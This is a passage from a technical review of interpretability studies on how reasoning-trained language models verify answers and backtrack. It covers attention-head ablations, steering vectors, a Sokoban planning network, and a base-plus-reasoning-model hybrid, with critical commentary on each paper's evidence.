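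The distilled model required a much larger intervention. The longer prompt spreads attention more thinly, so the researchers lowered the threshold from 10% to 5%, which selected 552 of the model's 1,920 heads. They found the "works" vectors by fitting a linear map between the two models' token embeddings and using it to transfer the probe's direction from the small model. Ranking the heads with these vectors gave a smaller set of 351, still 18% of the total.

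Removing either set of heads usually made verification fail partially, with the model correcting its own verdict, as in "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." Removing the smaller set was more effective, so some of the other heads may be irrelevant or counteract the effect. The results also depended on the threshold used to select heads. At 10%, removing the selected heads made verification fail fully in 0.4% of cases and partially in 25%. At 2.5%, the model abandoned the format much more often.

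The researchers take these corrections as a hint of a larger verification circuit, but a simpler explanation is possibly that the same heads produced them. They describe switching the heads off whenever a verdict is about to appear. If the heads were active again afterwards, they could have made the correction a few words later. The small model has less opportunity to correct itself because its format goes straight from one verdict to the next attempt. Keeping the heads off for the rest of the trace would distinguish between the two explanations.

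### A necessary part of a larger circuit

Ranking the heads in other ways also produced sets that disabled verification in the small model. In the table below, "included" refers to the three heads in layer 17.

| Ranking method | Heads removed | Included |
|---|---|---|
| Score, 200 vectors | 3 | 10, 11, 14 |
| Score, 50 vectors | 15 | 10, 11, 14 |
| Score, 100 vectors | 6 | 10, 11, 14 |
| Score, 300 vectors | 12 | 10, 11, 14 |
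| Attention to the target | 8 | 10, 14 |
| Similarity to the vectors' input weights | 17 | 11, 14 |
| Similarity to the probe | 17 | 10, 11, 14 |

(For 100 vectors, the paper gives the number of heads as 100 but lists six.)

Lee and colleagues conclude from these alternative sets that they have found a critical component, not a full circuit. However, all seven sets contain head 14 and at least one of the other two. Some heads in the larger sets may also be unnecessary, because if a ranking places an irrelevant head above an important one, the procedure removes both before verification fails.

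Ablation shows that the model needs these heads to confirm solutions, but not that the heads are enough to produce a confirmation. Researchers could test whether they are enough by copying the heads' output from a successful attempt into a failed one and seeing whether the model writes "this works". Copying output from a failed attempt into a successful one would also improve on zeroing the heads, which removes everything they contribute, including anything unrelated to the comparison.

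The larger limit is that Countdown states the target in the prompt, so the model can verify an attempt by looking back at it. A mathematics problem doesn't usually state its answer, so the model has to check its work against general knowledge or a second calculation. Lee and colleagues speculate that this kind of verification uses similar directions, but they didn't test this.

*How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems* examines the reasoning traces of two larger models, OpenAI's gpt-oss with 20 and 120 billion parameters, on a different puzzle, adapted from the Tower of Hanoi. Both models solve it about 95% of the time at high reasoning effort. The study identifies six common patterns in the traces, including systematic search and reasoning by analogy. It also finds that self-verification has an important influence on the outcome when the models are planning strategically.

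### Models that add correctly but miss the error

The Countdown model rejected a correct solution because it relied on its own faulty arithmetic. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) reports a related weakness in four small instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Phi-3 families, none of which is reasoning-trained.

The models read a short word problem with a worked solution, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", and judged whether the solution was valid. The researchers introduced an error into either the sum or the final answer. A model scored a point only if it rejected the faulty version and accepted the correct one. When the error was in the sum, accuracy ranged from 61% for Qwen2.5-1.5B to 99% for its mathematics-tuned version.

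To find the components responsible, the researchers compared the model's activations on faulty and correct versions. They estimated how much each connection between components affected the choice between "valid" and "invalid", using an approximation similar to those used to rank layers and sparse features. Fewer than 0.1% of the connections reproduced almost the full difference in scores between the two words. The circuits for the two kinds of error overlapped heavily.

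Many of the important connections ran through what the paper calls consistency heads. One such head is in layer 12 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model that splits 13 into two tokens, "1" and "3". When the sum and the final answer agree, this head links each digit of the answer to the matching digit of the sum. If one is 13 and the other is 16, it links the first digits but not the second.

A check of this kind should miss an error that appears in both the equation and the final answer, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", and the models usually did miss it. Accuracy fell to 12% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 3% in the mathematics-tuned model, and Phi-3, the best of the four, reached only 41%. Yet all four models always gave the correct sum when they had to complete the equation themselves.

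Bertolazzi and colleagues then tested whether the heads control the judgement. They took the attention patterns of six consistency heads from a prompt with a detectable error, multiplied them by between 3.1 and 3.4, and inserted them into a prompt with the same error in both places. Qwen2.5-1.5B became much better at detecting the error, and the other models showed similar effects with their own consistency heads. The test shows that these heads can drive the judgement, but at a strength that may not occur in normal use.

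The models' failure to use their own arithmetic may come from the order of the layers. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a linear probe could read the correct sum only in the higher layers, while the consistency heads are in layers 12 and 13 of 28. The comparison happens before the model has computed that 5 + 8 is 13. Phi-3, the only model in which the probe also did well in the middle layers, was the best at catching repeated errors. This fits the explanation, but a single model is weak evidence.

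An intervention on Qwen2.5-1.5B gives stronger support. The researchers took the activation at the first digit of the written sum in layer 22, where the correct result is available, and added it at the second digit in layer 1. Detection of repeated errors improved by around 81%, which must mean percentage points if the intervention nearly closed the gap. Accuracy on errors in the sum alone did not fall much. Qwen2.5-Math and Phi-3 also improved significantly after similar interventions.

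The Countdown model's three key heads are also near the middle of the network and also respond to a match between two numbers in the text. In both cases, the check can work well and still miss a wrong calculation.

This suggests one way that writing out a second calculation could help a reasoning-trained model. Earlier layers can't use a result that the model computes in its late layers at the same position. Once the model writes the result down, heads at any layer can compare it with the first answer. Neither study tested this idea, and a second calculation would help only if it didn't repeat the mistake.

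A check doesn't need to be perfect to improve a model's answers. Suppose that each attempt is right with probability $p$, and that the model accepts a right attempt with probability $a$ and a wrong one with probability $b$. If it keeps trying until it accepts an attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability that its answer is right is

$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}.$$

This is greater than $p$ whenever $a$ is greater than $b$. With $p = 0.2$, $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.05$, it is about 0.82. If the check accepts a repeated error as readily as a correct solution, then $a = b$ for those errors and checking doesn't help. In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) similarly prove that reflection improves the performance of small transformers that reason without natural language, provided their verification errors stay within suitable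 limits.

### Backtracking at a wall

The Countdown study doesn't explain how a model finds another attempt after rejecting one. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces both the rejection and the search for an alternative in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so a wrong push can make a level impossible to solve.

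This is a recurrent network, not a language model. It carries a hidden state from one moment to the next and processes the board as an image. It has three layers, which it runs three times before every move. It learned to play through RL over two billion steps, with a reward for solving levels and a small penalty for each move. It writes no text, so any backtracking takes place in its hidden state.

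Researchers can read the network's plans directly from its hidden state, which contains 96 grids, called channels, each with one value for every square on the board. In some channels, a high value at a square means that the network plans to push a box in a particular direction from there. Taufeeque and colleagues identified 59 channels that hold parts of a planned path. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly selected path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't only due to the number of channels erased.

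The network builds a path forwards from the box and backwards from the target. At each step, its weights extend the path by copying high values to neighbouring squares. The weights for continuing straight are larger than those for turning. Where two directions compete at a square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one wins.

Walls produce negative values in the path channels. The weights that extend a path then carry these values back along it, which weakens the path square by square. In one level, the path growing back from the target passes a fork and continues straight, then turns at one wall and runs into another. The negative value at the second wall spreads back to the fork, where the original direction weakens and the alternative replaces it. The new path then meets the one growing from the box, and the network solves the level.

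To test this explanation, Taufeeque and colleagues flipped the negative values near the second wall to positive, keeping their size. The network then planned a path straight through the wall instead of backtracking. They repeated the test on 512 levels, using cases where the value at a planned square had fallen by more than half just after a neighbouring square's value turned negative. Making the neighbour's value positive prevented the fall in 85.1% of cases in channels for moves further in the future, but in only 48.9% in channels for moves in the near future. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative values in those channels, such as choosing between competing paths.

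Backtracking also depends on the strength of the weights that maintain a plan. On boards much larger than those used in training, the planned path faded before its two ends met. Multiplying these weights by 1.2 let the network solve some of these larger boards. On a 40 × 40 board, a factor of 1.4 left it stuck in a loop, unable to abandon a bad path.

This account of backtracking is more complete than the Countdown study's because it identifies what triggers the change, how the signal travels and what happens when researchers block it. The researchers found the same kinds of path channels and connecting weights in four more networks trained from different random starting points. They couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels or explain how the network switches between boxes, and they caution that a transformer might learn a different algorithm. A wall is also visible on the board from the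 start, whereas a language model often has to infer that a line of reasoning has failed.

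## Backtracking signals already present in base models

A language model may develop an internal signal that a line of reasoning is going badly before it is trained to reason at length. Reasoning training would then only need to attach a new response, such as writing "Wait", to that signal. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, a 2025 paper by Jake Ward, Chuqiao Lin and two colleagues, looks for such a signal in Llama-3.1-8B, the base model of R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

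### A direction from the base model

Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 300 prompts in ten categories, the distilled model answered them, and GPT-4o marked the sentences that backtracked. The researchers then ran the base and distilled models on the same traces and computed a difference of means for each model. They followed the method of Venhoff and colleagues, but used activations from before the backtracking passage.

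Of the windows tried at various distances before the backtracking began, the best was about 13 to 8 tokens before it, usually at the start of the previous sentence. A direction from this window steered the distilled model better than one from the backtracking sentence. The earlier direction is also less likely to represent the word "Wait", which the model has not yet written at that point.

Steering worked best around layer 10 of 32. Adding the base model's direction there increased the distilled model's use of backtracking words about as much as adding the distilled model's own direction did. Neither direction made the base model backtrack.

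The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, far higher than random directions would have, so the models clearly share something. But both models were given the same text, and one is a fine-tuned copy of the other, so their directions for many other properties might match just as well. The paper doesn't report this comparison, although the researchers also built directions for deduction and for setting up a problem.

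The main measure of backtracking was the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm". Without steering, GPT-4o labelled 63% of sentences containing "wait" as backtracking. At the highest steering strength, it labelled only 48% that way, so steering may have added some uses of "wait" that didn't change the reasoning. GPT-4o also mislabelled some real backtracking as uncertainty. When the researchers checked the keyword matches themselves, they judged about 83% to be backtracking.

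### Noise, vocabulary and everyday activity

The researchers compared the base model's direction with five other additions to the activations: the average activation, random noise, a scaled copy of the activation itself, and the directions for deduction and problem setup. None increased "wait" nearly as much. The steering studies by Venhoff and by Cheng lacked this kind of random control.

Noise did, however, make the distilled model backtrack more often, though it still wrote coherent text. In a summary on the Alignment Forum, Ward, Lin and colleagues describe the increase as slight. The researchers did not establish its cause. Noise may make the model's predictions less certain, which would favour a common sentence opener such as "Wait". Alternatively, the model may respond to a disturbance in its own activations as it would to a mistake.

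They also tested whether the direction promotes backtracking words directly. Using the logit lens, they computed the average score that a vector $v$ gives to a set $B$ of tokens,

$$s(v) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B} w_t \cdot v,$$

where $w_t$ is the vector that the model's final step uses to score token $t$. The set contained every token that includes "wait" or "but". Base-model directions from early and middle layers did not promote these tokens. Directions from later layers did, but they were worse at producing backtracking.

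Taken literally, the set's definition also includes tokens such as "button", which would dilute any boost to "wait". The positive scores in later layers show that the measure can still detect a boost, but it captures only direct effects on the output. Steering at layer 10 must eventually make "wait" more likely, and the logit lens result implies that the distilled model's later layers convert the steering into that increase.

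The direction is a poor predictor of backtracking in ordinary use. The researchers measured unsteered activations along it and found it active in most contexts, including some where no backtracking followed. The model also sometimes backtracked while the direction was inactive. Steering needed a moderate strength to work. The researchers suggest that the direction is one of several signals the model combines. They did not remove it to see whether backtracking became rarer, so it is unclear how much the model normally relies on it.

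### What "repurposed" means

The paper's claim has two parts. The base model already represents some property that tends to precede backtracking, and fine-tuning taught later layers to respond to that property by backtracking. In terms of the earlier approximation, adding $\lambda u$ changes the score for "Wait" by

$$\lambda\,u \cdot g_{\text{base}} \quad\text{or}\quad \lambda\,u \cdot g_{\text{distilled}},$$

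where $g$ describes how each model's score responds to small changes at layer 10. If fine-tuning repurposed the direction, $u$ stayed roughly the same while $u \cdot g$ grew.

Counting words can't fully establish this growth, because the distilled model starts out much more likely to write "Wait". Suppose the base model gives the word a probability of 0.00001 at the start of a sentence, and the distilled model gives it 0.02. If pushing along the direction multiplies the odds by ten in both models, the probabilities rise to about 0.0001 and 0.17. The base model would still almost never write "Wait", despite the same tenfold increase in odds. Measuring the change in odds in the base model would distinguish a new response to the direction from a general increase in the word's frequency.

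The crosscoder comparison of the same two models also found that they share many features that promote "wait". This fits repurposing, but it leaves the same doubt about what training changed. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) examines a broader version of the claim using a hybrid of a base model and a reasoning model.

### Doubt or difficulty as the underlying signal

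The shared direction may represent something other than backtracking, such as doubt or the difficulty of the problem. The distilled model could then have learned to write "Wait" when that signal is strong. Ward, Lin and their colleagues also favour some abstract concept of this kind as the explanation. They tested whether it was uncertainty, but the results were inconclusive.

A general signal of uncertainty would explain why the direction is active almost everywhere, since a model could be more or less unsure at every token, and why the best window comes a whole sentence before backtracking. The subtraction could also leave some problem difficulty in the direction. If hard problems lead to more backtracking, they contribute more to the backtracking average than to the overall average. Comparing backtracking sentences with other sentences from the same trace would remove much of this effect.

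The best evidence that doubt can drive backtracking comes from the confidence direction that Cheng and colleagues built without any backtracking examples. It affected backtracking most at about the layers where it began to change stated confidence strongly, as one would expect if both behaviours draw on the same signal. All three models had undergone reasoning training, so the results don't show whether the signal came from pretraining.

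If the direction represents doubt, "repurposed" still fits, but the base model has a doubt signal rather than a backtracking signal. Steering should then affect the base model in ways that counting "wait" and "hmm" would not detect, such as making it hedge more or give lower confidence ratings.

### Small changes to many layers

Other researchers have approached the question from the opposite side, by asking how much of a model must change for it to reason better. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, restricted fine-tuning to a very small change in each weight matrix. They left the original matrix $W$ alone and trained two vectors, $a$ and $b$, so that an input $x$ produces

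$$Wx + (a \cdot x)\,b.$$

Each addition detects one direction, $a$, and writes another, $b$, in proportion to $a \cdot x$, which shows how active the addition is at each token. The researchers placed 448 such additions throughout Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, and trained them on 1,000 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. Together, the additions had less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model.

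| Benchmark | Before training | Small additions | All weights trained | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH-500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The additions to the feed-forward layers mattered most. The model still outperformed the original without the attention additions, but its performance fell sharply without the feed-forward ones, and on one benchmark it did worse than before training.

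These scores measure accuracy, and the evidence for a link to backtracking is weaker. One addition was consistently active on "Wait" and the punctuation around it, and a sparse feature built from all the additions was active on "Hmm". The researchers chose these examples for display. Activity on a word the model has already written also can't explain why it wrote the word.

Steering with the additions was inconclusive. It had a noticeable effect only at more than 50 times the normal activation, and at that strength the model tended to write "Wait". Together with the noise result, this suggests that a distilled model may backtrack more when almost anything disturbs it, so "Wait" appearing under strong steering is weak evidence of what a direction represents.

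### Attention heads that emerge during training

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked for attention heads that become important only after reasoning training. They compared prompts that included the opening of a reasoning trace, such as "Okay, so I have this problem", with prompts that included the opening of an ordinary answer, such as "To determine the". They estimated how much each connection in the model contributed to the difference in its predictions, and kept the 5,000 strongest connections as a circuit. A head is "emergent" if it appears in the trained model's circuit but not in the baseline's.

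The baseline, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, had 56 attention heads in its circuit for AIME problems. The distilled R1 model of the same size had 32 emergent heads, and fine-tuning the baseline on reasoning traces produced 34. RL produced 19 or 20, depending on the training problems. Most new heads stayed in the circuit during fine-tuning, but during RL, heads entered and left as the reward rose and fell.

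As in Venhoff and colleagues' comparison, the distilled model's baseline is an instruction-tuned sibling of its starting model rather than the starting model itself. The researchers' own training runs don't have this problem.

Park and colleagues tested whether the heads mattered by setting about five to ten of them to zero at a time. The table shows the accuracy of two distilled R1 models on AIME 2024 and on AMC, which has easier competition problems.

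| Heads removed | 1.5B, AIME | 1.5B, AMC | 7B, AIME | 7B, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 81.9 |
| Emergent heads | 26.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 78.3 |
| Heads only in the baseline's circuit | 30.0 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 83.1 |
| Heads from a trivia circuit | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

In the smaller model, removing the emergent heads lowered accuracy on all four benchmarks, but removing the baseline's heads lowered AMC accuracy more. In the larger model, removing the emergent heads improved accuracy on three of the four benchmarks, though the rise from 40.0% to 53.3% on AIME amounts to four more problems solved. In a pilot test on the smaller model, replacing the heads' outputs with averages caused about the same drop in AMC accuracy for emergent and baseline heads, from about 60% to about 50%.

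Removing the heads that emerged in fine-tuning had a much larger effect, cutting accuracy on AIME, AMC and MATH almost to zero. But the scores listed for the intact model (13.3%, 38.5% and 56.0%) are those of the baseline before fine-tuning. If the researchers removed the heads from that baseline, as the results table indicates, the heads were already essential before fine-tuning. They would then be missing from the baseline's circuit because of the method's cut-off or choice of prompts, and "emergent" would mean only that their role in this comparison had grown.

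Park and colleagues also examined Qwen3-8B, which can run with or without written reasoning, and found no attention heads active only when reasoning was on. This suggests that the two modes share most of their heads.

None of these tests counted how often a model checked its work or backtracked. The circuits describe how a model begins an answer, and the ablations measure whether the answer is right. The closest evidence is a single trace in which the fine-tuned model reached the correct answer to an AIME problem, 540, wrote "But wait, hold on", rechecked its arithmetic and eventually answered 286. Lee and colleagues' Countdown experiments are more informative about the role of attention heads in verification, because they measured whether a model confirmed a correct solution.

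### Gains from a single added vector

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used RL to train steering vectors without changing the model's weights. This continues the approach of *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*. They trained either one vector at every layer or a vector at only one layer. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

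| Model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, random sampling | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Before training, always the likeliest token | 24.8 | 21.5 |
| One vector (layer 14 in Qwen, 12 in Llama) | 40.0 | 24.5 |
| A vector at every layer | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| All weights trained | 43.8 | 26.4 |

All the trained models used random sampling. Relative to untrained models sampled the same way, vectors at every layer recovered about 96% of the gain from full training, and a single vector recovered about 87%. But always choosing the most likely token produced about a third of the gain in the untrained Qwen model and two thirds in the untrained Llama model. RL may have helped here largely by making the output more predictable, especially in Llama.

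In Qwen, the last layer's vector mainly made the model begin its answer with "To". Adding that word to the prompt, without any vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's effect. The corresponding word in Llama was "Step". The vector in Qwen's second-to-last layer worked mostly through the feed-forward part. It favoured words such as "calculations" over "solution". It also favoured line breaks and the symbols that open Python comments.

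A fixed vector can't add a new circuit, so these gains must come from computations the original weights could already perform. This supports the broader idea that reasoning training draws on existing abilities, but it doesn't show that checking is one of them. The researchers measured accuracy and word preferences but not backtracking, and the words they highlight have little to do with doubt.

The vectors also transferred between related models. Vectors trained on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B gave the instruction-tuned version 74% of the improvement it got from its own vectors. The figure was 94% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but for one pair of 7-billion-parameter models the transferred vectors reduced accuracy. Directions can therefore remain useful after fine-tuning, even when they mainly affect how a model opens and formats its answers. The overlap between the two Llama models' backtracking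 directions may be another example of this. If so, the distinctive effect of reasoning training is on how the later layers respond.

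## Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base model

If reasoning training mainly teaches a model to use abilities it already had, a base model should improve a great deal when something else triggers those abilities at the right moments. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, which Constantin Venhoff, Iván Arcuschin and three colleagues first posted in October 2025, tests this with a hybrid of a base model and a reasoning model. The base model generates the text, and the reasoning model's activations determine when to steer it and towards which behaviour.

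The researchers call this approach constructive model diffing. It tries to build the difference between the base model and the reasoning model from a few understandable parts, then measures how much of the reasoning model's performance those parts recover. A crosscoder instead takes two finished models apart and compares the pieces. The first version of the paper concluded that reasoning training in general teaches a model when to use what it knows. The revised version, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, keeps that conclusion for RL but reverses it for distillation.

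### Sorting sentences into categories

The hybrid needs a list of behaviours to steer towards. Venhoff and colleagues had written such a list themselves for their steering vectors, but here the researchers derived it from the reasoning models' activations. They collected reasoning traces on 12,102 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and averaged the activations within each sentence, which gave about 430,000 sentence vectors.

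The researchers then trained very small SAEs on these vectors, with between 5 and 50 features, compared with tens of thousands in the SAEs used to study "wait". At most three features could be active for any sentence. With so few features, each one has to cover a common type of sentence. OpenAI's o4-mini read examples of each type and named it. The researchers scored the resulting lists on how reliably a judge model could recognise each category, how well sentences fitted their categories, and how distinct the categories were. Scores rose more slowly beyond about 10 to 20 categories, and the final lists have 5, 10 or 15.

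Many of the categories are unsurprising, such as "Problem Restatement" and "Numeric Computation". Others seem to follow the subject of the question, such as "Stating Legal Rules" in R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. When a person labelled 15 categories from Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B without seeing o4-mini's names, eight labels matched exactly and six partly. In the partial matches, the person tended to name a topic, such as calculating physical properties, where o4-mini had named a kind of reasoning, such as applying known formulas. The paper counts the partial matches as support for the categories, but they also suggest that some categories mix topics with kinds of reasoning. Ma and colleagues' finding that sparse features often respond to wording is another reason for caution. The hybrid can still work with imperfect categories, as long as they help to choose a useful vector.

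The researchers also checked whether the categories depend on the random starting point of training. They retrained one SAE five times, and 93% of its features had a match in each of the other runs, where a match meant a cosine similarity above 0.7. There is some doubt about this result because, according to an appendix, the vectors for *different* categories usually had cosine similarities near 1 across SAE configurations. If that held here, unrelated features would also count as matches. But that is hard to reconcile with the matched features' average similarity of only 0.886.

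### How the hybrid works

For each category, the researchers trained a vector in the base model without changing the model's weights. They took the reasoning model's answers to 9,794 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and fed them to the base model. The base model's most likely next token matched the one in the answer at many positions, and the researchers trained only on the positions where it differed. At each of these, they passed the reasoning model's activation through the SAE and took the most active category, $c$, as the label.

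They then shifted the base model's activation $h$ at a layer a little over a third of the way through the network,

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha(h, c)\, V_c,$$

where $V_c$ is the vector for the category and $\alpha$ is a strength that can't be negative. Training adjusted both to make the trace's next token as likely as possible. A small neural network computes $\alpha$ from the base model's activation, so the same vector can push hard in one context and barely at all in another.

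When the hybrid answers a new question, both models predict the next token. If their top predictions agree, the hybrid writes that token. If they disagree, the SAE picks a category from the reasoning model's activation, and the base model predicts again with that category's vector added. The hybrid writes this second prediction, so every token comes from the base model. For example, suppose the base model's top prediction is "The", the reasoning model's is "Let's", and the most active category is "Problem Decomposition". Adding the vector may change the base model's prediction to "Let's", leave it as "The", or change it to something else.

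The measure of success is the share of the gap in accuracy that the hybrid closes,

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning} - \text{base}}.$$

If the base model scores 50%, the reasoning model 90% and the hybrid 80%, recovery is 30/40, or 75%.

### Recovery after RL and after distillation

The revised paper tests nine pairs of models on GSM8K, MATH-500 and 1,000 other competition problems held out of training. Four of the reasoning models are Open-Reasoner-Zero models, trained only with RL. Another four are distilled R1 models, and the ninth, QwQ-32B, was trained with both RL and distillation.

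The Open-Reasoner-Zero pairs recovered roughly 76% of the gap on average. The distilled pairs with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters recovered essentially nothing, and those with 14 and 32 billion recovered about 15% to 20%. QwQ-32B recovered about 20%. The paper reports an 11% average for distillation, but its four distilled pairs average about 8.5%. The average reaches about 11% only if QwQ-32B is included, although the paper labels that model "mixed".

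The comparison is cleanest at 32 billion parameters because Open-Reasoner-Zero, the distilled R1 model and QwQ all started from Qwen2.5-32B. The Open-Reasoner-Zero pair recovered far more than the other two. The paper also compares two pairs at 1.5 billion parameters, but their starting models differ as well as their training. The RL model started from Qwen2.5-1.5B and the distilled one from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

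The results of training the vectors support the same conclusion. On all three sets of held-out questions, the vectors for the Open-Reasoner-Zero pairs became much better than those for the distilled pairs at making the base model predict the reasoning model's next token. The researchers conclude that RL teaches a model when to use behaviours its base model already has, whereas distillation changes the behaviours themselves. The plain-language summary of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* goes further, calling what distillation taught "genuinely new skills".

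Both results could have a more ordinary cause, a difference in writing style. RL trains a model on its own text, so the model's style can stay close to the base model's. A distilled model takes on the style of DeepSeek-R1, whose traces open with phrases such as "Okay, so I'm trying to figure out". The base model would predict such text less accurately even if it could do the same reasoning in its own style. The share of steered tokens is consistent with this explanation. The hybrid steers exactly where the two models disagree, which on average was 5% to 12% of tokens in the Open-Reasoner-Zero pairs and 12% to 24% in the distilled pairs.

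Frequent disagreement also makes the hybrid's task harder. During training, the base model always continued a trace that the reasoning model had written. In use, it continues the hybrid's own text, so each token that departs from the reasoning model's style takes the text further from what the vectors were trained on. With a distilled pair, this can happen more often.

All four RL models also came from one project and one training recipe. QwQ-32B went through RL too, but its hybrid recovered little, possibly because of its earlier fine-tuning. Building a hybrid from the fine-tuned QwQ checkpoint from just before RL would separate the effects of the two stages.

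### What the first version claimed

The October 2025 version used the four distilled pairs and QwQ-32B, but no Open-Reasoner-Zero models. Its best results came from two pairs that recover little in the current version.

| Reasoning model | First version, MATH-500 | Revised version, average of three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 17.7% | about 0% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 3.5% | about 0% |
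| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 60.4% | about 15–20% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 57.1% | about 15–20% |
| QwQ-32B | 91% | about 20% |

In the paper's first version, the distilled 32-billion-parameter pair recovered 81.8% on GSM8K. The researchers concluded from results like this that base models can already carry out the same reasoning patterns as reasoning models. They suggested that distillation, too, may mostly teach smaller models when to use various strategies, but they say the opposite in the revised paper.

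The final version of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* classifies QwQ-32B as mixed, but the first version treated it as an RL model. An earlier ICML abstract must also have put it in the RL group, since it counts five RL-trained models and four distilled ones. The mixed label describes QwQ's training better, but it also helps the headline comparison, because including QwQ, at about 20%, would lower the RL group's average from 76% to about 65%.

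The models in the table did not change between versions, so the fall in recovery must come from changes to the method or the evaluation. At each steered position, the first version of the hybrid tried several steering strengths and several choices of how many earlier tokens to steer. It then kept the candidate token to which the reasoning model assigned the highest probability, so the reasoning model helped choose the words. The first version also used a general "bias" vector that applied regardless of category. The revised method replaces the search with the small network that sets $\alpha$, trains no bias vector and uses a plainer prompt. These changes were made together, so it is unclear which mattered most.

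Even within the first version, Qwen2.5-32B's baseline score on MATH-500 was 59.4% in the comparison with the distilled model and 63.4% in the comparison with QwQ. With the higher baseline, recovery for the distilled pair would have been about 50% instead of 57%.

QwQ's recovery fell from 91% in the paper's first version to about 20% in the revised one, which makes low recovery hard to interpret. If low recovery meant that training had taught new skills, the first version's result would imply that QwQ had learned hardly any. The revised paper interprets low recovery more cautiously in its framework than in its summary. Under the framework, low recovery suggests that the reasoning model learned something this construction can't represent. That could be a new skill, or one the base model already has but that a single added vector fails to trigger.

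### What the reasoning model still contributes

High recovery is also ambiguous, because the reasoning model runs throughout. Where the base and reasoning models agree, which is at about 88% to 95% of tokens in the Open-Reasoner-Zero pairs, the hybrid writes the token the reasoning model would have chosen after the same text. At the remaining positions, the vectors have been trained to make the base model write the reasoning model's token.

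If the models disagree at a share $d$ of positions and the vector yields the reasoning model's token at a share $s$ of those, the hybrid departs from the reasoning model's choice at a share

$$d(1-s)$$

of positions. With $d = 0.06$ and $s = 0.5$, an answer of 500 tokens contains 15 departures. With $d = 0.13$ and $s = 0.3$, it contains about 45. (The values of $s$ are invented.) Some of the difference in recovery between RL and distillation could simply reflect how closely each hybrid follows its reasoning model.

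A hybrid with 5 to 15 vectors can't have memorised the answers, as the researchers point out in reply to a related worry, but the reasoning model can still supply information about each new problem as the hybrid writes. Choosing one of 10 categories conveys at most 3.3 bits. If the hybrid steers 25 tokens in an answer, the choices could convey up to 83 bits, and a whole number below 1,000 needs only about 10. The timing of the steering could convey more. The small number of vectors therefore doesn't rule out that the answer reaches the base model this way, though these upper limits don't show that it does.

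The network that sets the steering strength is also much larger than the vectors. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose activations have 1,536 dimensions, ten vectors contain 15,360 numbers, while the strength network has roughly 790,000. It learned from the reasoning model's traces how strongly to steer in each context. Some of the knowledge of "when" may therefore be stored in this network, which is part of neither original model.

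The first version tests how much each part of the hybrid contributes, using the best pair, Qwen2.5-32B with QwQ-32B, on MATH-500.

| Version of the hybrid | Accuracy | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 63.4% | 0% |
| Bias vector only | 76.8% | 64% |
| Random vectors in place of the trained ones, plus bias | 77.2% | 66% |
| Category chosen at random, plus bias | 77.8% | 69% |
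| Full hybrid | 84.4% | 100% |

About two thirds of the gain remained without category-specific steering. The researchers found that the bias vector captured general features of style and structure, such as fuller, more tutorial-like explanations. The trained vectors and the right choice of category together added the remaining gain of roughly seven points. With 500 problems, this effect is probably real, but it is much smaller than the headline figure.

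The random-category test changed which vector the hybrid used, but not when it steered. The paper cites the result as evidence that the timing of each behaviour is crucial, yet the test doesn't show how much worse the hybrid would do if it steered at the wrong positions.

The revised paper repeats its ablations with two RL pairs, Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B and 32B. None of the ablations takes the timing from the base model, which would be the most informative control because the central claim is that the base model lacks this information. One version could steer whenever the base model is unsure of its next token. Another could use a classifier trained on the base model's activations to predict the category. If either hybrid did nearly as well, the base model would already contain much of the "when" too, but if both failed, the claim would be considerably stronger.

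Part of the gap may also come from the prompt. In the revised evaluation, the reasoning models are told to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. The base model and the hybrid receive only the question, after the words "Answer the following question". The researchers left out the longer instruction so that any reasoning would come from the steering and not from the prompt. The gap therefore includes whatever the base model would have gained from that instruction, and a hybrid can recover that part by starting to work in steps. This is a serious possibility because Sinii and colleagues found that adding the single word "To" to a prompt reproduced most of the effect of one of their trained vectors.

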